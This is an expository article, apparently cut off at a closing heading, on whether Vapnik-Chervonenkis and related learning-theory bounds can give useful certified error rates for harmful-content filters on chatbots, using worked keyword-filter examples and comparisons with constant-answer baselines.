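# Can learning-theory risk bounds certify the error of a harmful-content classifier?

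## What it would mean to certify a harmful-content filter

A risk bound is a theorem that puts a ceiling on a learned classifier's error rate on new examples from the same source as its training examples. The ceiling is the classifier's error rate on the training examples plus a penalty. Risk bounds come from statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when a rule fitted to some data will also hold for further data. Companies that run chatbots use learned classifiers to keep harmful material out of conversations. A low enough ceiling would let a developer state a useful maximum error rate for such a classifier, with a known chance that the statement is wrong.

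### The filter and its two errors

A safety classifier, also called a filter, guardrail or guard model, is a learned model that labels a prompt or a response as harmful or harmless. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) describes these filters as components that inspect a user's input or a model's output and either block it or let it through. The example from here on is a filter that reads a prompt and the chatbot's response and outputs "harmful" or "harmless".

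The filter needs both the prompt and the reply because the harm often lies in the reply. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a large public collection of labelled prompt-response pairs, gives the example of a user who asks how to synthesise methamphetamine. A detailed recipe makes the pair extremely harmful, but a reply that steers the user away from the idea can make it harmless. Annotators labelled a pair harmless only if they saw no risk in any of 14 categories, including hate speech, self-harm and animal abuse.

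A filter's miss rate is the share of harmful pairs it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless pairs it blocks. Jawad and colleagues point out that a missed attack can expose the system behind the filter, while a blocked harmless request mainly makes the product less usable. They therefore cap the miss rate and look for the filter that passes the most harmless traffic under that cap. The standard risk bounds, however, work with a single number that pools the two errors.

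### Training error, held-out error and true risk

Write $x$ for a prompt-response pair, $y$ for its correct label and $h(x)$ for the filter's answer. A developer trains the filter on $n$ labelled pairs. The training error is the share of those pairs that the filter gets wrong:

$$\hat{R}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq y_i]$$

The bracket counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The true risk is the probability that the filter errs on a fresh pair from the same source $D$:

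$$R(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[h(x) \neq y]$$

These are the textbook definitions, and *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) applies them to this kind of filter. Nobody can compute the true risk, because nobody has every pair that the source could produce. The training error is computable but tends to understate the true risk, because training adjusts the filter to do well on the training pairs. A filter that stored its training pairs with their labels and answered "harmless" to everything else would have a training error of zero but catch no new harmful pairs.

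To avoid this, developers keep some labelled pairs out of training and measure the error on those. This held-out error is not biased in the filter's favour, but it is only an estimate of the true risk. Suppose the true risk is 5% and the developer tests on 1,000 held-out pairs. The expected count is 50 errors, but the actual count will commonly fall anywhere between about 36 and 64, depending on which pairs happen to be chosen. A held-out error of 4% is therefore compatible with a true risk of 5%. A bound, by contrast, limits the true risk itself. Developers can also get a bound from held-out data by adding an allowance for chance, which is how Jawad and colleagues obtain theirs.

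The true risk depends on the mix of traffic as well as on the filter. If a share $p$ of the pairs is harmful, then

$$R(h) = p \times \text{miss rate} + (1-p) \times \text{false alarm rate}$$

If 10% of traffic is harmful, a filter that misses half of the harmful pairs and blocks 1% of the harmless ones has a true risk of 0.05 + 0.009, or about 6%. A filter's true risk can therefore seem acceptable even when it misses much of the harmful content.

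### What a certificate promises

A certificate is a number $B$, computed from the sample $S$, that the true risk stays below with a stated probability over the draw of the sample:

$$\Pr_{S}\,[R(h) \leq B] \geq 1-\delta$$

The quantity $1-\delta$ is the confidence level. Lamb and colleagues set it at 95% throughout, so $\delta$ is 0.05.

The probability here refers to the random draw of the sample. If 100 developers each draw their own sample, train a filter on it and compute a certificate at the 95% level, on average at most five of the certificates will be false, and the calculation doesn't reveal which ones. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, counts this among the legitimate reservations about such guarantees. They describe what a developer can expect before the sampling and the learning. Strictly, they imply only that a reliable method selected the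 resulting classifier.

The gap widens if developers announce a certificate only when the number comes out low. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), a paper on training controllers from recorded behaviour, distinguishes two rates. Its theorem limits the share of all runs of the procedure that end in a wrong certificate. Someone who holds a certificate wants to know what share of the issued certificates are wrong. If 1,000 runs produce 100 certificates and 50 of those are wrong, the first rate is 5%, which meets a 5% limit, but the second is 50%.

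A certificate of this kind also covers only the filter's average error, so it does not identify the pairs on which the filter fails or guarantee a correct answer on any particular pair. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) uses "certify" in a stricter sense, which requires a classifier to give the right answer at every point of a region in its internal representation of harmful text. The paper tested three classifiers, and all of them failed.

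Finally, "error" means disagreement with the recorded label. In Ji and colleagues' data, annotators agreed on the harmful-or-harmless label 81.68% of the time. When two annotators label the same pair differently, a filter that gives one answer per pair must disagree with one of them. Part of the measured risk may therefore come from the labels, and a better filter would not remove that part.

### Separate draws from one fixed source

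Every certificate of this kind rests on the independence assumption, which says that training and future examples are drawn from one fixed source and that no draw alters the chances of the next. Banf (2019), in *Learning Theory and Support Vector Machines*, notes that the classical bound assumes nothing else about the data, so the developer need not know what harmful content looks like or how common it is. This generality is the theory's main attraction, but it is also a reason its upper bounds on error can be high, since they must hold even for the least favourable source.

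For a filter that reads prompts and responses, the source includes the chatbot. Lamb and colleagues list what must stay fixed between certification and use: the chatbot's weights, the procedure by which it picks its words, its system prompt (the standing instructions from its operator) and the population of user prompts. The theorem applies even if the source is hostile, as with Egida, one of their four data sets, which consists of attempts to trick chatbots into harmful answers. But if the operator replaces the chatbot with a newer version, the source changes and the old certificate no longer applies. Such a change is called distribution shift.

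Real datasets can also strain the other half of the assumption, that examples are drawn independently. BeaverTails contains 333,963 labelled pairs, but Ji and colleagues report that only 99,734 are distinct, because several annotators labelled each pair. Those distinct pairs share 16,851 prompts. Lamb and colleagues train and certify on 300,567 of the labelled entries and treat each as a separate draw, though at least 200,000 of them must repeat another pair in the sample. The penalty in a bound shrinks as the number of examples grows, so counting three labels for one pair as three draws can make the bound lower than the evidence warrants.

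### When a certificate is vacuous

A certificate is vacuous when its ceiling on the error rate is no lower than one the developer already knows. For example, a certificate of 1 is vacuous because an error rate can never exceed 100%. Lamb and colleagues report certificates of 1.000 for every filter they adapted with the most widely used method.

A ceiling below 1 can still be almost uninformative. A "filter" that labels every pair "harmless" without reading it raises no false alarms but misses everything harmful, so its true risk equals the harmful share of the traffic. If 10% of the traffic is harmful, its true risk is 0.10. A certificate of 0.15 for a trained filter on the same traffic is therefore no evidence that the trained filter does anything useful, because labeling everything harmless already has a lower risk.

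The traffic determines how demanding this baseline is. *WildChat* (2024), a collection of over a million logged conversations with ChatGPT, applied two automatic toxicity classifiers to each turn and counted the turns that at least one flagged. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) ran the same two classifiers on 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had shared publicly. BeaverTails is very different because its prompts come from people who were trying to provoke harmful answers.

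| Source of text | Harmful or toxic share | Better constant answer | Error of that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10% | "harmless" | 0.10 |
| *WildChat*, user turns | 10.46% | "harmless" | 0.105 |
| *WildChat*, chatbot turns | 6.58% | "harmless" | 0.066 |
| Yan and colleagues, user turns | 2.9% or 4.1%, by tool | "harmless" | 0.029 or 0.041 |
| Yan and colleagues, chatbot turns | 1.6% or 3.2%, by tool | "harmless" | 0.016 or 0.032 |
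| Ji and colleagues, labelled pairs | 55.36% | "harmful" | 0.446 |

The shares for real conversations are rough estimates. In *WildChat*, both tools flagged only 3.73% of user turns, about a third of the turns that at least one flagged, and toxicity is narrower than harm. People could also use the WildChat chatbot anonymously, which may have drawn more toxic users than usual. Even so, a certificate of 0.20 would be informative on BeaverTails, where the better constant answer errs on 44.6% of pairs, but vacuous for traffic like that of ordinary chatbot users.

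A certificate can also beat the baseline without ensuring a low miss rate. Misses are only some of the errors, so if a fraction $p$ of the traffic is harmful, a certificate $B$ limits the miss rate to $B/p$. With 10% harmful traffic, a certificate of 0.08 beats the baseline but still allows a filter that misses 80% of the harmful pairs. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 10% this way would require a certificate of 0.01, or 0.003 with 3% harmful traffic.

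### What the filter could have been

Training selects a filter from a set of candidates called the hypothesis class. A small class might contain the filters that label a response "harmful" whenever it includes at least $k$ words from a fixed list, so that training only has to choose $k$. A very large class contains every filter that some setting of a neural network's weights can produce. Size matters because a larger class is more likely to contain a filter that fits the training data by luck. A filter that labels pairs by coin toss has about one chance in a million of getting 20 training pairs all right. Among a million such filters, the odds are better than even that at least one gets all 20 right, and its true risk is still one half. The penalty in a classical bound therefore grows with the richness of the class, as measured by its VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of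 examples that the class can label in every possible way.

Prior knowledge is what the developer assumes about the task before seeing the sample and uses to limit or rank the hypotheses. In Sterkenburg's account, it enters the theory mainly through the choice of hypothesis class. A simpler class gives a stronger guarantee, but only that training will probably find a filter close to the best one in the class, which may itself be poor. Even the best word-list filter, for example, cannot tell a drug recipe from a warning that uses the same words. The theory does not determine which class to choose, and no class does well on every source. A certificate at least exposes a bad choice, because a class without a good filter leaves a high training error, and the certified ceiling on error can be no lower than the training error.

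Current guard models are at the opposite extreme from a word list. If a developer trained all their parameters, they would be overparameterised, meaning that they would have more adjustable parameters than training examples. The largest guard models that Lamb and colleagues certify have 8 billion parameters, and their data sets hold between 792 and 300,567 training examples. Even with the largest data set, that is more than 26,000 parameters per example. Lamb and colleagues note that classical bounds are typically vacuous for such models, and Sterkenburg reports a wider doubt about whether the standard theory can explain how large networks generalise at all. Lamb and colleagues avoid the problem by freezing the large model and training only an adaptor, a small set of numbers that adjusts it.

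### The question and the evidence

The question is whether a certified bound on a harmful-content filter's error can be far enough below the error of a constant answer to be useful, and how much a developer gains by limiting the hypothesis class in advance to rules that prior knowledge makes plausible. Theorems show how the bound depends on the number of examples and on the class, and certificates computed for real guard models give the actual values. Tests on held-out pairs estimate the true risk directly, so they show how far above it the bound lies and whether this simpler test would have served as well. Measurements on data unlike the training data cover the case that the independence assumption excludes, in which a filter is used on prompts or chatbots that its training sample did not represent.

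## The Vapnik-Chervonenkis bound and structural risk minimisation

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) bound is the classical upper bound on a learned classifier's true risk. Its penalty depends only on the number of training examples, the VC dimension of the hypothesis class and the permitted chance of a false certificate. The bound comes from a result in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971). The paper gives conditions under which the largest gap between observed frequency and true probability in a whole class of events shrinks as the sample grows. For a filter, the event is a mistake, its frequency is the training error and its probability is the true risk. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had drafted the results by July 1966 and announced them in 1968, three years before they published the proofs.

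The formulas below use Vapnik's notation. The number of labelled examples is $l$ (previously $n$), and the permitted probability of a false certificate is $\eta$ (previously $\delta$). The letter $h$ now stands for the VC dimension, so a filter is written $f$.

### One filter, fixed in advance

Suppose a developer writes a filter before seeing any labelled pairs and then counts its errors on $l$ of them. Each pair is like one toss of a coin that lands on "error" with probability $R(f)$. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result of probability theory, limits the chance that the observed share of errors falls far below that probability:

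$$\Pr\,[R(f) \geq \hat{R}(f) + \varepsilon] \leq e^{-2l\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\eta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a ceiling for a single classifier, as Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, shows. With probability at least $1-\eta$,

$$R(f) \leq \hat{R}(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{2l}}$$

With 10,000 pairs and $\eta = 0.05$, the square root is 0.012. If the filter gets 20% of the pairs wrong, the certified upper bound on its error rate is 21.2%.

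Domke points out in *Learning Theory*, a set of lecture notes, that this formula requires far more examples to improve accuracy than to improve confidence. Cutting the penalty to a tenth takes a hundred times as many examples. Cutting $\eta$ to a tenth, from 0.05 to 0.005, only raises the penalty from 0.012 to 0.016. The extension to many filters depends on the penalty growing this slowly as $\eta$ shrinks.

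### Finitely many filters

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to a trained filter's error on its training pairs, because training selects the filter for its low error on those pairs. Domke imagines 100 classifiers, each with a misleading error rate on 1% of all possible samples. If those samples don't overlap, every sample is misleading about one of the classifiers. When that classifier's measured error rate is lower than its true error rate, training is likely to select it.

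The remedy is the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. If the class contains $M$ filters, the developer allows each a failure probability of $\eta/M$. The chance that any of them fails is then at most $\eta$, and with probability at least $1-\eta$ every filter in the class satisfies

$$R(f) \leq \hat{R}(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\eta)}{2l}}$$

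The ceiling holds for all $M$ filters at once, so it holds for whichever one training selects. With 10,000 pairs, the penalty is 0.012 for one filter, 0.020 for a hundred and 0.029 for a million. With only 20 training pairs, the penalty for the million coin-toss filters is 0.65. A filter that gets all 20 right by luck therefore has a certificate of 0.65, which is above its true risk of 0.5.

Domke notes that this argument already covers any class of rules run on a digital computer, because the computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits. A rule with 11 weights of 32 bits each has $2^{352}$ possible settings, and with 10,000 pairs the penalty is 0.11. He finds the trick distasteful, since the rest of the theory treats weights as real numbers, and the resulting bound is not particularly tight.

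### Infinitely many filters

A linear rule on keywords gives each keyword a weight, adds the weights of those that occur in a response, and answers "harmful" if the total exceeds a threshold. If the weights can be any real numbers, there are infinitely many such rules and $\ln M$ is infinite. But two rules that give the same answers on all $l$ training pairs have the same training error, so the sample gives no reason to prefer either. We therefore count the different patterns of answers, or labellings, that the class can produce. The growth function $m(l)$ is the largest number of labellings that the class can produce on any $l$ examples.

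The word-count filters answer "harmful" when a response contains at least $k$ listed words. If ten responses are sorted by how many listed words they contain, raising $k$ switches the answers from "harmful" to "harmless" starting at the low end. The class therefore produces at most 11 of the 1,024 possible labellings of the ten responses.

A class shatters a set of examples if it can produce every possible labelling of that set. Its VC dimension $h$ is the size of the largest set it shatters. The word-count filters can shatter a single response, since a low $k$ makes it harmful and a high $k$ makes it harmless, but they cannot shatter two. For example, if one response contains two listed words and another contains five, no $k$ marks the first as harmful and the second as harmless. The filters therefore have a VC dimension of 1.

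Linear rules on $d$ keywords have VC dimension $d+1$. They shatter a set of $d+1$ responses in which one has no keywords and each of the others contains a different single keyword. A rule labels a response harmful when a constant $b$ plus the weights of the keywords present is above zero. We can therefore produce any labelling of this set by setting $b$ to $+\tfrac12$ if the response without keywords should be labelled harmful and $-\tfrac12$ otherwise, and giving each keyword the weight $+1$ if its response should be labelled harmful and $-1$ otherwise.

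Linear rules on $d$ keywords cannot produce every harmful/harmless labelling of $d+2$ responses, whichever responses are chosen. *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* (Burges, 1998) proves this for any $d$. With two keywords, the responses are points in a plane, and a rule is a straight line with "harmful" on one side. Among any four points, either one lies within the triangle formed by the other three, or the four are the corners of a convex quadrilateral. No line can separate the inner point from the other three in the first case, or one pair of opposite corners from the other pair in the second.

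For linear rules the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters, but this does not hold for all classes. Burges describes a class with one parameter $\alpha$, which labels a number $x$ by the sign of $\sin(\alpha x)$. A suitably large $\alpha$ can produce any labelling of the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, however long the list, so the VC dimension of this class is infinite.

Sauer's lemma connects the VC dimension to the growth function. For $l \geq h$,

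$$m(l) \leq \sum_{i=0}^{h} \binom{l}{i} \leq \left(\frac{el}{h}\right)^{h}$$

so a class with finite VC dimension produces a number of labellings that grows only like a power of $l$, while the number of conceivable labellings doubles with each example. Seldin proves the lemma by setting one example aside. Some labellings of the other $l-1$ examples occur with both labels of the missing one. Those labellings cannot shatter any $h$ of the remaining examples, because with the missing example added back the class would shatter $h+1$. The maximum count for $l$ examples and dimension $h$ is thus no more than the count for $l-1$ examples and dimension $h$, plus the count for $l-1$ examples and dimension $h-1$. Sums of binomial coefficients follow the same rule.

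The remaining difficulty is that the true risk concerns pairs outside the sample, where filters that agree on the sample may differ. Vapnik and Chervonenkis dealt with this using a ghost sample, an imaginary second sample of $l$ pairs. If some filter's true risk exceeds its training error by $\varepsilon$, then with probability at least one half its error on the ghost sample exceeds its training error by $\varepsilon/2$ or more. It is therefore enough to limit the chance that some filter's error differs greatly between the two samples. Together the samples contain only $2l$ pairs, on which the class produces at most $m(2l)$ labellings. The two samples can be treated as a random split of these $2l$ pairs into halves. For any one labelling, a split that puts far more of the errors into one half is improbable, and the union bound extends this to all $m(2l)$ labellings.

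For linear rules on ten keywords, $h$ is 11. With 10,000 pairs in each sample, the two samples hold 20,000 pairs, which can be labelled in about $10^{6020}$ ways. The class can produce at most about $4 \times 10^{40}$ of these labellings, and the natural logarithm of $4 \times 10^{40}$ is only 94.

### Vapnik's formula

The form of the bound used for all VC arithmetic from here on comes from Vapnik (1991), in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*. With probability at least $1-\eta$, every filter $f$ in the class satisfies

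$$R(f) \leq \hat{R}(f) + \sqrt{\frac{h\left(\ln\frac{2l}{h}+1\right) - \ln\eta}{l}}$$

Here $R(f)$ is the true risk, $\hat{R}(f)$ the training error, $h$ the VC dimension of the class, $l$ the number of training examples and $\eta$ the permitted probability that the bound fails. The term $h(\ln(2l/h)+1)$ is the logarithm of Sauer's upper bound on the number of labellings of $2l$ examples. The term $-\ln\eta$ is positive and grows with the required confidence, but at 95% confidence it is only about 3.

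Other statements of the bound have the same form but different constants. Burges divides $\eta$ by 4, which changes the penalty for ten keywords and 10,000 examples from 0.098 to 0.099. Textbook proofs that favour simple steps give larger penalties. On the same example, the penalty is 0.20 with the constants in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), a survey of the field, and 0.28 with Seldin's. Vapnik's version therefore favours the theory, since its penalty is among the smaller ones.

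The penalty depends mainly on the ratio of $h$ to $l$. Burges calculates that with 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the penalty exceeds 1 once $h/l$ passes 0.37. The bound would therefore be vacuous for linear rules on 4,000 keywords trained on 10,000 examples, even if they made no training errors. If a class can label any $2l$ examples in every possible way, the logarithm of the number of labellings is $2l\ln 2$. This is proportional to $l$, so more data never lowers the penalty.

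Vapnik also gives a sharper version for small training errors. A filter with a true risk of one half has the most variable error count, and the ordinary formula has to allow for that much variation in every filter. A filter that rarely errs has a much steadier count. Writing $E$ for the square of the ordinary penalty, the sharper bound is

$$R(f) \leq \hat{R}(f) + 2E\left(1 + \sqrt{1 + \frac{\hat{R}(f)}{E}}\right)$$

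With no training errors, the penalty becomes $4E$ (Vapnik prints $2E$ for this case, which does not follow from his formula). For ten keywords and 10,000 examples, that is 0.039, well under the ordinary penalty of 0.098. But comparing the two formulas shows that the sharper penalty is lower only when the training error and the ordinary penalty add up to less than 0.25. At a training error of 0.20, the sharper penalty is 0.109, slightly higher than the ordinary one.

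### Choosing a class by its guaranteed risk

A larger class usually allows a lower training error, but its penalty is higher. Structural risk minimisation is Vapnik's procedure for balancing the two. Before seeing the sample, the developer arranges the candidate filters in nested classes $S_1 \subset S_2 \subset \dots$, each with a higher VC dimension than the last. This arrangement has to come from prior knowledge of the task, because the theory doesn't supply one. The developer then finds the filter with the lowest training error in each class, adds the penalty for that class, and keeps the filter with the lowest sum. Vapnik calls this sum the guaranteed risk. Burges calls this a misnomer, because the sum is a bound on a risk rather than a risk, and the bound holds only with a certain probability.

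In an invented example, a developer has 10,000 labelled pairs, half harmful, and a list of 1,000 keywords that an expert ranked by importance beforehand. The three classes are the linear rules on the first 10 keywords, the first 100 and all 1,000. The classes are nested because, for example, a rule on 10 keywords is also a rule on 100 with 90 weights at zero. The lowest training errors in the three classes are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.06, respectively.

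| Keywords | VC dimension | Training error | Penalty, 10,000 pairs | Guaranteed risk, 10,000 pairs | Guaranteed risk, 100,000 pairs | Guaranteed risk, 1,000,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 101 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

With 10,000 pairs, structural risk minimisation selects the smallest class, although its filter makes more than three times as many training errors as the best rule on 1,000 keywords. The last two columns assume that the training errors stay the same on larger samples. On those samples it selects the class with 100 keywords, and even a million pairs are not enough to justify using all 1,000.

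The certified error bound of 0.30 is lower than the error of a constant answer on this source, but a filter could meet it and still miss 60% of the harmful pairs. The bound would be vacuous on ordinary chatbot traffic.

Strictly, the developer has computed three certificates, and each may fail with probability $\eta$. Seldin divides $\eta$ among the classes before seeing the data. Giving each of the three classes a third of $\eta$ raises the penalty for ten keywords from 0.0983 to 0.0988. For an infinite sequence of classes, one can give class $i$ the share $1/(i(i+1))$, because these shares add up to 1. Comparing classes therefore adds very little to the penalty, almost all of which comes from the size of each class.

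The calculation doesn't establish that the rule on ten keywords is the best of the three, because the true risk of the rule on 1,000 keywords might be 0.08. Burges stresses that the bound is only a guide, and that a machine from a class with higher VC dimension can perform better at the same training error.

### The digit experiments of 1991

Vapnik supports the method with results on handwritten digits from a US postal database, with 9,709 training and 2,007 test examples. A five-layer neural network trained only to minimise its training error got 5.1% of the test digits wrong. Training with a special form of weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduced the error to 4.1%, and blurring the images first reduced it to 3.95%. Vapnik counts both as structural risk minimisation, because a limit on the weights or a degree of blur defines a nested series of classes. A variant that fits a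 separate predictor around each test image had an error of 3.3%, compared with about 2.5% for people.

The improvement from 5.1% to 4.1%, about 20 fewer mistakes on the test set, is evidence that restricting the class led to a better network. It does not establish a tight certificate, because Vapnik reports neither a VC dimension nor a guaranteed risk for any of these networks. Under the sharper formula, certifying an error of at most 5.1% from 9,709 examples would require a VC dimension of at most 14, even with no training errors. The class of linear rules on the pixels of a 16-by-16 image already has a VC dimension of 257.

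Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues (1991) did compute guaranteed risks in a companion paper, *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition*. They trained linear classifiers on 600 digit images and tested them on 600 others. They varied the strength of the weight decay and estimated an effective VC dimension for each setting. As the decay grew stronger, the training error rose and the effective dimension fell. The guaranteed risk and the test error were lowest at the same setting, where the effective dimension was a third of the nominal one. The test error there was 6.3%, compared with 12.7% with almost no decay.

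The method succeeds here as a way of choosing the setting. A developer who chooses by guaranteed risk can also keep the test set for measuring the final error, whereas one who chooses by test error needs another test set to get a reliable estimate.

The same guaranteed risk was useless as a certificate. Guyon and colleagues rescaled its curve to fit it into their figure. With 600 examples and a dimension of about 86, a third of the nominal one, Vapnik's formula gives a penalty of about 0.73, more than eleven times the test error. Their best classifier, which also used products of pairs of pixels, had an effective dimension of 196 and a test error of 0.8%, and its penalty is 0.96. Even these numbers are not strictly certificates, because Guyon and colleagues calculated the effective dimension from the training images, and the theorem requires a VC dimension that does not depend on the sample.

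A bound can rank classes well even if it is far too high for all of them, because the choice depends only on which class has the lowest bound. Domke says the bound on the gap between training error and true risk is often hundreds of times the actual gap, yet the class it selects is sometimes quite good. He adds that structural risk minimisation has firmer theory behind it than cross-validation, which compares classes on held-out data, but does not necessarily work better.

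### Why the method is so cautious

The bound has to hold for every possible source of data and for every rule in the class, not just the one that training selects. Each step of the derivation makes the bound looser to achieve this generality.

Hoeffding's inequality assumes nothing about the filter except that it gets each example right or wrong. Domke compared the inequality's bound with exact probabilities and found it reasonably close when the error rate is one half, but far too high when it is one tenth. The bound is loosest at the low error rates that a developer hopes to certify.

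The union bound adds up the filters' chances of failure as if no two ever failed on the same sample, but similar filters tend to fail together. Domke drew 50 random linear classifiers and repeatedly measured their error rates on 50 examples. The largest gap between observed and true error was below 0.138 in half of the trials, whereas the union bound gave 0.230. The excess is modest with 50 classifiers, and it was smaller at high confidence levels. The VC bound uses the same addition over as many as $10^{40}$ labellings.

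The growth function is a maximum over all possible sets of examples, but real responses may fall into patterns on which the class produces far fewer labellings. *Statistical Learning Theory* notes that the VC dimension ignores the particular source of the examples and that the resulting bounds are often rather loose.

Burges tried to violate the bound with a "notebook" classifier, which stores the labels of $m$ training examples and gives one constant answer to everything else. Unlike the filter that memorises all its training pairs, the notebook has limited room, so its VC dimension is only $m$. Burges showed that the bound holds for every size of notebook up to the size of the sample. For example, on a source where half the pairs are harmful, the notebook's true risk is 0.5. With 10,000 training pairs and room for 100, its training error is about 0.495 and its penalty is 0.25, so the bound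 is about 0.75, which is 0.25 above the true risk.

Some of this caution is unavoidable. Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk Bounds for Statistical Learning*, review a lower limit showing that, for any learning method, there is a source on which the learned classifier's expected risk exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at least a constant times $\sqrt{h/l}$. A much smaller penalty could not be valid for every source, because it would imply that training always gets closer to the best rule than this limit allows. More refined proofs can remove the logarithm from the corresponding upper limit, but not the square root.

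Massart and Nédélec nonetheless call this worst-case view over-pessimistic. The square-root rate is unavoidable only for sources whose correct labels are close to a coin toss for some examples. If the example fully determines the label and the class contains the right rule, the excess risk shrinks roughly like $h/l$. For ten keywords and 10,000 pairs, $\sqrt{h/l}$ is 0.033 and $h/l$ is 0.0011, before constants. The excess risk can shrink nearly as fast with noisy labels if one label is clearly more probable for every example, say at least 75% to 25%. This condition is an assumption about the source, and the VC bound requires none. The condition is also doubtful for harmful content, because the disagreement among the BeaverTails annotators suggests that they would split almost evenly on some pairs.

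## How prior knowledge about harmful content changes the bound

A developer can lower the penalty by removing rules from the hypothesis class before seeing the sample, without assuming anything about the source of the data. Knowledge about harmful content suggests which rules to remove. If that knowledge is false, the bound still holds for the rules that remain, but the best of them will make more errors, which will raise the training error.

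The proof of the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bound requires only that the examples are drawn independently from one source and that the class of rules does not depend on them. The class need not contain a correct rule, or even a useful one.

### Ten policy questions

A hypothetical filter receives only the answers to ten yes/no questions about a response. Each question is about a warning sign from a content policy, such as a drug dose or a named target. The answers can combine in 1,024 ways, and a rule labels each combination harmful or harmless. The developer has 28,984 labelled responses and wants 95% confidence.

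Without prior knowledge, the class contains every rule for labeling the 1,024 combinations, so its VC dimension is 1,024, and Vapnik's formula gives a penalty of 0.42.

Suppose the developer believes that adding a warning sign never makes a response safer. Rules that respect this belief are monotone. *Monotone Classification with Relative Approximations* (2025) defines a classifier as monotone if its output at one point is never lower than its output at any point that the first one dominates. Here, one combination of warning signs dominates another if it contains all the other's signs and at least one more.

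A monotone rule cannot label a combination harmful and one that dominates it harmless, so no set in which one combination dominates another can be shattered. Any other set can be shattered, because a monotone rule can label any chosen combinations in it harmful, along with everything that dominates them, and label the rest harmless. The VC dimension is therefore the size of the largest set in which no combination dominates another. The 252 combinations with exactly five signs form such a set, and by Sperner's theorem (1928), no larger one exists. With a VC dimension of 252, the penalty is 0.24.

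The developer might instead believe that the signs simply add up, and so allow only linear rules. These have a VC dimension of 11 and a penalty of 0.06, but the belief can easily be false. Suppose a response is harmful if it names both a person and a weapon, or both a substance and a dose, while other pairs of signs are harmless. In a linear rule, the weights of the two harmful pairs add up to the same total as those of two harmless pairs, person with substance and weapon with dose. The harmful pairs therefore cannot both exceed the threshold while the harmless pairs both stay below it. A monotone rule can classify all four pairs correctly.

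### Counting the rules instead

Because the filter can receive only 1,024 different inputs, each of these classes is finite, and the simpler formula for finitely many filters applies. There are $2^{1024}$ rules in all, so the penalty is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1024\ln 2 + \ln 20}{2 \times 28{,}984}} \approx 0.11$$

This is about a quarter of the figure from the VC dimension. The VC formula allows for the labellings of 57,968 different examples (the real sample plus the ghost sample), but this filter can distinguish only 1,024 kinds of response.

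Upper and lower limits on the number of monotone rules are enough to bound their penalty. The 1,024 combinations can be sorted into 252 chains, in which each combination adds one sign to the one before. Along a chain, a monotone rule switches from "harmless" to "harmful" at most once. Multiplying the numbers of possible switching points for all the chains gives fewer than $10^{167}$ rules. There are at least $2^{252}$, because the rules can label the 252 five-sign combinations in every possible way. For the linear rules, Sauer's lemma limits the number of labellings of the 1,024 combinations to about $3 \times 10^{25}$.

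| Rules allowed | VC dimension | Penalty from VC dimension | Number of rules | Penalty from counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,024 | 0.42 | $2^{1024}$ | 0.11 |
| Monotone | 252 | 0.24 | $2^{252}$ to $10^{167}$ | 0.06 to 0.08 |
| Linear | 11 | 0.06 | at most $3 \times 10^{25}$ | 0.03 |

Prior knowledge lowers the penalty under both methods, but by much less when the developer counts rules. Restricting the classifier from all rules to monotone ones lowers the penalty by 0.18 using VC dimension and by at most 0.06 using counting.

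### What a false belief costs

Suppose the ten answers fully determine whether a response is harmful, but the belief that the correct rule is monotone is false. Of all responses, 7% state a drug dose with no other warning sign and are harmful. Another 6% state a dose and describe the symptoms of an overdose. Both features count as warning signs under the policy, but these responses are harmless medical advice. A monotone rule that blocks the first group must also block the second, which gives an error of at least 6%, and a rule that allows the first group has an error of at least 7%. Every monotone rule therefore has a true risk of at least 6%.

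On 28,984 examples, the lowest training error of any monotone rule will be close to 0.06 if the rest of the traffic fits the belief. The VC certificate is then about 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.30, which is valid even though the belief is false. The class of all rules has zero training error but a higher certificate, 0.42.

It has not produced the better filter. Marcondes, Simonis and Barrera (2022), in *The Role of Prior Information and Computational Power in Machine Learning*, give the condition under which a restriction lowers the true risk:

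$$\Delta_{\text{bias}} + \Delta'_{\text{est}} < \Delta_{\text{est}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{bias}}$ is how much worse the best rule in the smaller class is than the best rule in the larger one. The estimation error $\Delta'_{\text{est}}$ is how far the trained rule falls short of the best rule in the smaller class, and $\Delta_{\text{est}}$ is the same quantity for the larger class.

In the example, $\Delta_{\text{bias}}$ is 0.06. A filter trained on the class of all rules copies the label of every combination in the sample, so it can err only on combinations missing from the sample. A combination that makes up a share $p$ of the traffic is missing with probability $(1-p)^{28984}$. Across all 1,024 combinations, the expected share of traffic in missing ones is at most 1.3%. The unrestricted filter's average true risk is therefore at most 1.3%, compared with at least 6% for the monotone filter.

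The VC certificates rank the two filters wrongly because the formula penalizes the larger class too heavily. Certificates based on counting rank them correctly by a narrow margin, at 0.111 for all rules and at least 0.115 for monotone ones.

### How far to simplify

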